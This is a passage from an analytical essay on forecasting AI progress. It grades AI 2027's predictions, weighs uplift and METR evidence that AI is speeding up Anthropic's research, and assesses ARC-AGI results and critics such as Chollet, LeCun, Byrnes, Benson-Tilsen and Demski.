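The scenario made many checkable predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with events and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the estimate was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. The authors thought events in early 2026 had closely matched the scenario's section on coding automation. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened.

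This is a respectable record for such a detailed forecast. In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters found the scenario far-fetched. They expected bottlenecks in research, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions looked uncomfortably close to reality and that its forecasters were revising their own forecasts.

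But the grade barely tests the causal part of the forecast, in which AI speeds up AI research, because that effect was still small. The forecasters estimated that AI made algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025. They treated algorithms as half of progress, so by their estimate AI made overall progress only about 5 percent faster. Someone who expected the same trends but no such speedup would have made nearly the same predictions for 2025 and received nearly the same grade. Kwa similarly doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

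The only graded quantity from the causal part of the forecast, how much AI speeds up research, scored poorly, at 17 percent. One author explained in a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level of the speed-up, and less because of its growth. AI Futures Project adds that when it published AI 2027, it hadn't seen a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. This explanation is fair, but it means that the forecast's feedback loop started from too high a value.

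### Measuring the speed-up

Time horizons are a weak basis for such a model because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs. So in August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach the target in about May 2028.

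The target level is now a smaller problem than it was, since raising it from 20x to the full model's 32x delays the date by only three or four months. The weak point is the estimate of the present uplift. METR measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in an experiment, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4x. The automated coder arrives around September 2027 if the forecast starts from 4x, and in spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04x.

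The doubling time has a similar problem. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for one unusually good model gives a doubling time of three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he trusts colleagues whose impression is that growth is slower. Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. The agreement justifies only a little confidence, because he chose the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

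Much better evidence arrived on 5 November 2026 with METR's report on Anthropic. The table shows what different people had measured by then.

| Quantity | Value | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' speed with AI | 1.04x to 1.2x | METR's experiment |
| Programmers' speed with AI, April 2026 | 4x | survey of Anthropic's employees |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | about 12x | Anthropic's employees, in informal polls and interviews |
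| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | METR's report, using Anthropic's own index |
| Share of the acceleration that comes from AI | about 80 percent | METR's judgement |

The last three rows come from accounts of the report in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It also thought that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's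 research, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with a pace of progress that has only doubled. Kwa's equation raises labour to the power α, which he puts between about 0.1 and 0.35. With α = 0.26, twelve times the labour makes progress 1.9 times as fast in the short run. With α = 0.35, a little over six times the labour would have the same effect. If employees exaggerate their productivity gains, the true gain may be sixfold and α may be higher. We can't tell these cases apart from the overall pace, although they imply different returns once AI does most of the work.

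### What the November report changed

The AI Futures Project's forecasters responded to METR's report by moving their dates much earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2029, and at the end of that year Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032. After the report, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

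Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the benchmarks and other observations now indicated. The project calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the original scenario. The forecasters had spent the previous year weakening the feedback in their models, but the actual feedback now seemed stronger than they had first assumed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

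METR's finding is good evidence that the loop exists. It supports the step that sceptics of AI 2027 found hardest to believe in 2025, that AI would soon make AI research noticeably faster. It doesn't show whether the returns are above or below one. A pace that has doubled once is consistent with either an accelerating loop or one that has already produced most of its speedup. Only the next few doublings can distinguish the two, and outsiders will see them late because the fastest models are unreleased.

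Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. His position seems more defensible, since a median that moves three years mainly because of one report was not well supported before, and its new value depends largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

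### When guessed causes are better than no causes

A causal model with guessed parameters has little advantage over the plain trend for a forecast one or two years ahead. Each guess adds error, and as long as the causes keep changing at their usual rate, the trend already includes their effects. AI 2027 added feedback to try to improve on the trend, and within eight months its forecasters' own corrections had moved the predicted date by up to five years.

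A causal model is better than a plain trend when a cause is about to change in a way not seen in the past data. Suppose governments agreed to freeze the computing power of AI companies. A plain trend can't predict the effect. In Kwa's model, effective compute would grow 5x a year at first instead of 13x, and more slowly later, so a thousandfold increase would take more than four years instead of under three. The exact figures depend on guesses, but any plausible guesses give a substantial delay. The AI Futures Project has added training runs to its model partly to study such policies.

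Automated research is also a change without precedent in the data, so leaving it out of a forecast isn't neutral. But plausible values of p fall on both sides of 1, so the result depends on guesses, and a single date from such a model is no more reliable than its least certain input. An honest way to use the model is to widen the range of dates in both directions, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025 when he kept the model's median but raised the chances of both very early and very late arrival.

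The forecasters had METR's series and, later, rough series for uplift and revenue. They listed more inputs than anyone before them, but estimated most of the values by judgment. They named several conditions that could change the trend, including limits on computing power and data. The most important was AI's own contribution to research, and they could not say whether it would speed up or slow down the trend in the long run. Their target level was once uncertain by a factor of 14,000 in Lifland's estimate. Switching to uplift made the target much clearer, but they then depended on what employees of AI companies say about their own productivity.

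## ARC-AGI and forecasts made from a theory of what AI lacks

AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would gain the abilities they still lacked as research went on. Some critics think one of those abilities is different in kind from the others, and that developers won't get it by making present systems larger. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves held a version of this view in 2011, when they thought human-level software would have to wait for a science of the brain. More recent critics are more specific about which ability is missing. If they understand intelligence better than people who extend trend lines, their predictions should be better too.

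### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, set out his theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a system's intelligence by its skill at a task. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet argued that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill even if it is poor at learning.

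He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what a system knows at the start, and experience is the information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach the same skill on the same tasks, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 90. The first is five times as intelligent by this measure.

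Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, and Chollet conceded that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical, so he designed a test in which all test-takers were meant to have roughly the same priors and experience. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or moving a shape until it touches another. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, small numbers and straight lines. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not practise on them.

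He made three predictions, none with a date. He wrote that no existing technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. He expected a solver to search for short programs written in a special language, with core knowledge built in by its developers. He also thought that a program that matched people on ARC should be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims highly speculative and warned that it might turn out to be possible to solve ARC through shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

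In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that scaling up language models would not solve ARC, because they mostly apply patterns memorised in training and do not adapt while in use. He thought the promising methods were program search and further training on each puzzle's examples during the test. When Patel asked whether a model that scored 80 percent on ARC within a year would be AGI, Chollet said it quite possibly would.

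### Three generations of ARC

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. It renamed the original test ARC-AGI-1 and released harder versions in March 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
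| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2025 | GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | spring 2025 | o3, released version | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
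| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's set-up | 99.9% |

The average person fails many ARC puzzles, although they are usually described as easy for people. In 2019 Chollet tried ARC on three people with high IQs, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and colleagues found that ordinary people averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people within two tries, but the average tester solved only about 60 percent. The best models passed these averages on the first test in December 2024 and on the second by February 2026.

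Test conditions and costs also differ. OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on most of ARC's public training puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives 24 percent as the best competition result of 2025, but that entry had to run offline on limited hardware, while Google's model had no such limits. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by more than a factor of a thousand.

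ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it in few moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who completed a level as the baseline for that level.

The two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the programs that show a model the game and pass back its moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies, and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

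Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still eight times as high. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness can affect scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where the two settings were retained reasoning and condensed histories.

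It is unclear which harness is better for comparing Astra with people. Human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Provider Adapter gives the model something similar, so it may match the human test more closely. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models with each other.

### Whether the theory failed

On one reading, Chollet's theory failed. He thought deep learning could not approach ARC, but deep-learning systems now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. They did so without the hand-built language or the hard-coded core knowledge, which Chollet had called critical to progress in general AI. Models also did well on each new test sooner. They took five years on the first, less than a year on the second, and about six months on the third.

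The other reading is that Chollet was right about the systems he was describing. In a 2025 talk, he said that developers had scaled up basic language models about 50,000-fold since 2019, but that the models' ARC scores had risen only from 0 to about 10 percent. The large rise came with o3, which generates a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. In December 2024, Chollet called o3 a surprising advance and wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same result. He also predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and it did.

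Chollet had spoken of adapting at the time of use as the missing ingredient three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. This makes the second reading more credible than if he had identified the ingredient only after seeing the results. Astra's behaviour also partly fits his idea that a solver would search for programs. ARC Prize found that the model created a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves, although Chollet had expected developers to build such a language.

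Other evidence fits the second reading less well. In June 2024, days after the launch of a large prize for solving ARC, Ryan Greenblatt got about 50 percent on a public set of puzzles with GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. He had it write roughly 8,000 short programs per puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. This was program search, which Chollet recommended, but it relied on a kind of model he considered a detour. With the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning effort was set to "none". So these games don't require long reasoning before each move, at least once a model has been trained as Astra was and can remember what has happened.

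The forecast about efficiency, which is central to the theory, failed more clearly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. With the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

That still doesn't make Astra more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. The number of moves measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, and the definition also counts priors. Astra's training gave it far more knowledge than any person has, and nobody has measured how much of that knowledge helps with such games. A system with huge priors could complete a level in half the moves a person needs and still score lower than the person under Chollet's formula. ARC was supposed to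 avoid this problem by requiring only core knowledge, but a test can't prevent a model from using its other knowledge.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has reached this, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. It took the same position at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet was less consistent, since he had said that 80 percent on the original ARC might well mean AGI, but when o3 reached that score, he denied that it meant AGI. He had added in the interview that he would prefer to see the score from a model trained only on core knowledge, which o3 was not.

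The tests may measure something narrower than Chollet hoped. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the worry that ARC defines intelligence so narrowly that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. A newer benchmark in *PotARCin* (2026) checks whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related tasks. Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had not established whether success on ARC predicts success elsewhere.

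The theory was better at predicting which systems would fail on ARC than how long AI would keep failing. Someone who accepted it in June 2024 would have been right that scaling alone was making little progress on ARC. If they had concluded that a good score was many years away, they would have been wrong within six months, because OpenAI was already working on the ingredient Chollet had named. Extending the trend would have been no better, since the score had risen by about 5 points in four years. The mathematics forecasts for 2022 missed a similar jump. In 2025 Chollet said he had shortened his own estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five.

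### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks language models lack a world model. He means an internal simulation of how the world changes, which a system could learn from video and use to plan its actions. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an architecture that would predict abstract summaries of what happens next instead of words or pixels.

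LeCun has made at least three testable predictions. In January 2022 he said everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within little more than a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun chose the example, and he was wrong about what models can learn from text, though one correct answer doesn't prove that a model understands objects.

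LeCun based his second prediction on multiplying the chances of success at each step. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and cannot recover, it gets 37 percent of 1,000-token answers right, but only about 0.005 percent of 10,000-token answers. He concluded that models that write one token after another are bound to fail at long answers. But current systems can recover from mistakes, and they complete tasks of many hours on METR's tests, usually writing far more than 10,000 tokens.

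The third prediction has a deadline of January 2030. In January 2025 LeCun said that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. Developers have since added reasoning, tools and memory, but language models remain at the centre of their leading systems.

### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Liron Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* describes the ingredient Byrnes thinks they lack as actor-critic reinforcement learning, modelled on the brain. In such a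 system, one part chooses actions while another estimates how well things are going, and the system learns from the difference between that estimate and what happens.

Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs essentially one learning algorithm, simple enough for the genome to specify, and that no one has discovered it yet. He believes language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so they cannot easily go far beyond what people already know. He also expects the brain-like algorithm to need very little hardware, perhaps one gaming computer. If so, we can learn almost nothing from trends in training compute and time horizons about when it will arrive, and a small group could find it with little warning.

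This proposal is the most specific, but it is also hard to test in advance. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes predicted that language models would plateau before they could transform the world. He later added a note calling "plateau" a poor choice of word. A chess program, for example, would get stuck at 50 percent on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, however much its chess improved. Language models might likewise improve enormously at some abilities and never acquire others. The clarification is fair, but it leaves the prediction compatible with any progress that falls short of transforming the world.

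The claim that human knowledge limits language models is easier to test. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. If that proof holds up, systems built on language models can go beyond the text they learned from, at least where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Byrnes could reply that answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check, and that a better test would be one of his own examples, founding and running a large company without human help.

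### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

The longest argument over a missing ingredient is *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on AI safety. Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as a system that has very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. He thinks this takes several algorithmic ideas that evolution found and people mostly haven't. In his view, current systems lack the ability to originate ideas. A child forms the concept of a chair largely alone and then learns the word, while a language model gets the concept from human writing.

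He accepts that the trend is real but disputes what follows from it. If the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, nobody should expect horses to pull a skyscraper soon. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people invented other technologies. He also distrusts the recent rise because, he argues, it came from distilling human writing, and that source is already being used as fully as it can be.

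Demski began by giving a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2030. He pointed out that AI companies had changed their methods twice in about two years when the old ones fell short, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. They could also keep trying until something worked. He had been impressed by a contest in which small models matched GPT-2 after training on about as much text as a child encounters, which suggested to him that the method does not inherently need large amounts of data. He also thought that even uncreative AI might speed up research by quickly building and testing people's existing ideas.

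By the end he had lowered his estimate to 30 percent. He thought 568 times more training compute, with no other change, would give at most a 10 percent chance by July 2030. So his estimate also depended on new ideas, and the two men disagreed mainly about how many were needed and how hard they would be to find.

When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

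- come up by themselves with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
- do insightful science on their own
- match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data

The first two need human judges, who may disagree. Proving a conjecture, for instance, is not the same as inventing a concept. The third is much better because a developer could settle it with a published training run. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. All three are still open because the few years have not passed.

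A reader who found neither side fully convincing proposed a clearer test in the comments. He thought the systems of 2025 were much worse at acting than at answering questions, and noted that Claude could not run a vending machine sensibly. He said that competent action would raise his probability of short timelines to at least 75 percent, and agreed that time horizons above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would count. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached that range less than a year later. Someone using his test would therefore have had to move toward short timelines in 2026, although he could object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

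### What an unspecified ingredient says about dates

Demski compared the talk of creativity to a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which people keep redefining what AI lacks as whatever it can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen answered that when a model does something impressive, people conclude that the model is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task required less intelligence than they thought.

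Both conclusions can be right, but they don't cancel each other out. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 percent chance that current methods already contain everything needed. He thinks a system has a 90 percent chance of passing some test if they do and a 50 percent chance if they don't. If the system passes, he should raise his 10 percent to 17, and after passes on three independent tests he should be at 39. Real tests are far from independent, so the true shift is smaller, but it is zero only if he thought beforehand that the missing ingredient made no difference to the chance of passing, in which case he shouldn't have proposed the test.

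Forecasters also reply that people who can't say what is missing can't say that it will take long to find. The table shows how much this matters under a simple model, in which AGI needs a certain number of further ideas as important as reasoning, and these ideas arrive at random. It gives the chance that all of them will arrive within five years. Demski's two examples suggest a rate of about one idea every two years. Benson-Tilsen thinks the necessary ideas are much rarer and that most researchers never have one, so the last column assumes one every ten years for the whole field.

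| Ideas still missing | One idea every two years | One idea every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 39% |
| 2 | 71% | 9% |
| 3 | 46% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.02% |

Benson-Tilsen gives less than a 4 percent chance that AI companies' current work will lead to AGI by 2030. To get a figure that low from this model, he must know either that at least three ideas are missing and come slowly, or that about seven are missing and come at the faster rate. Demski's original 60 percent requires no more than two missing ideas at the faster rate. Neither has evidence for such precise claims. Treating all eight cases as equally likely gives 34 percent, but that weighting is arbitrary.

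Benson-Tilsen argues that ignorant people should spread their probability widely, and that doing so implies late dates. Whether it does depends on the scale they use. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 100 years, the chance that it arrives in the first five is 5 percent. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one year to 100 years, as in Erdil's estimate of the compute needed, the chance is 35 percent. These figures are close to Benson-Tilsen's and Demski's own estimates, so part of their disagreement may be about how to spread probability when you know nothing, which no measurement of AI systems can settle.

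So the reply works equally well against any confident date, early or late. Wide uncertainty does favour the forecasters in one respect, because it includes a substantial chance of AGI within a few years, which most sceptics deny. It doesn't settle what people should do about that chance. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts a wide range of dates but still thinks most people should prepare for the early ones, when he expects risks to be higher and work to achieve more. Benson-Tilsen wants more work on plans that need decades, but he also thinks even a 0.1 percent chance of AGI by 2030 is reason enough to stop all attempts to build it.

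The later evidence makes early dates somewhat more likely. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research supports Demski's point that an uncreative AI can help people find what AI lacks. Benson-Tilsen had allowed for a speed-up, but doubted that research that leads to AGI would go more than twice as fast. He does not think most of what AI companies do is research of that kind. If he is right about that, METR measured the speed of the wrong kind of research, but he has not said how an outsider could tell the two kinds apart.

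These critics mostly had no data series, apart from Chollet's ARC scores, and their main claim didn't require one. They thought they knew an input that others had overlooked and a condition under which the trend would break. The input Chollet identified did matter, and developers supplied it within months. AI systems turned out to handle LeCun's clearest examples without the input he had identified. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes may yet be right. They set the target level by what an AGI must be able to do, which is more relevant to the question than a score or a number of operations, but a forecaster has nothing to measure until a system does it.
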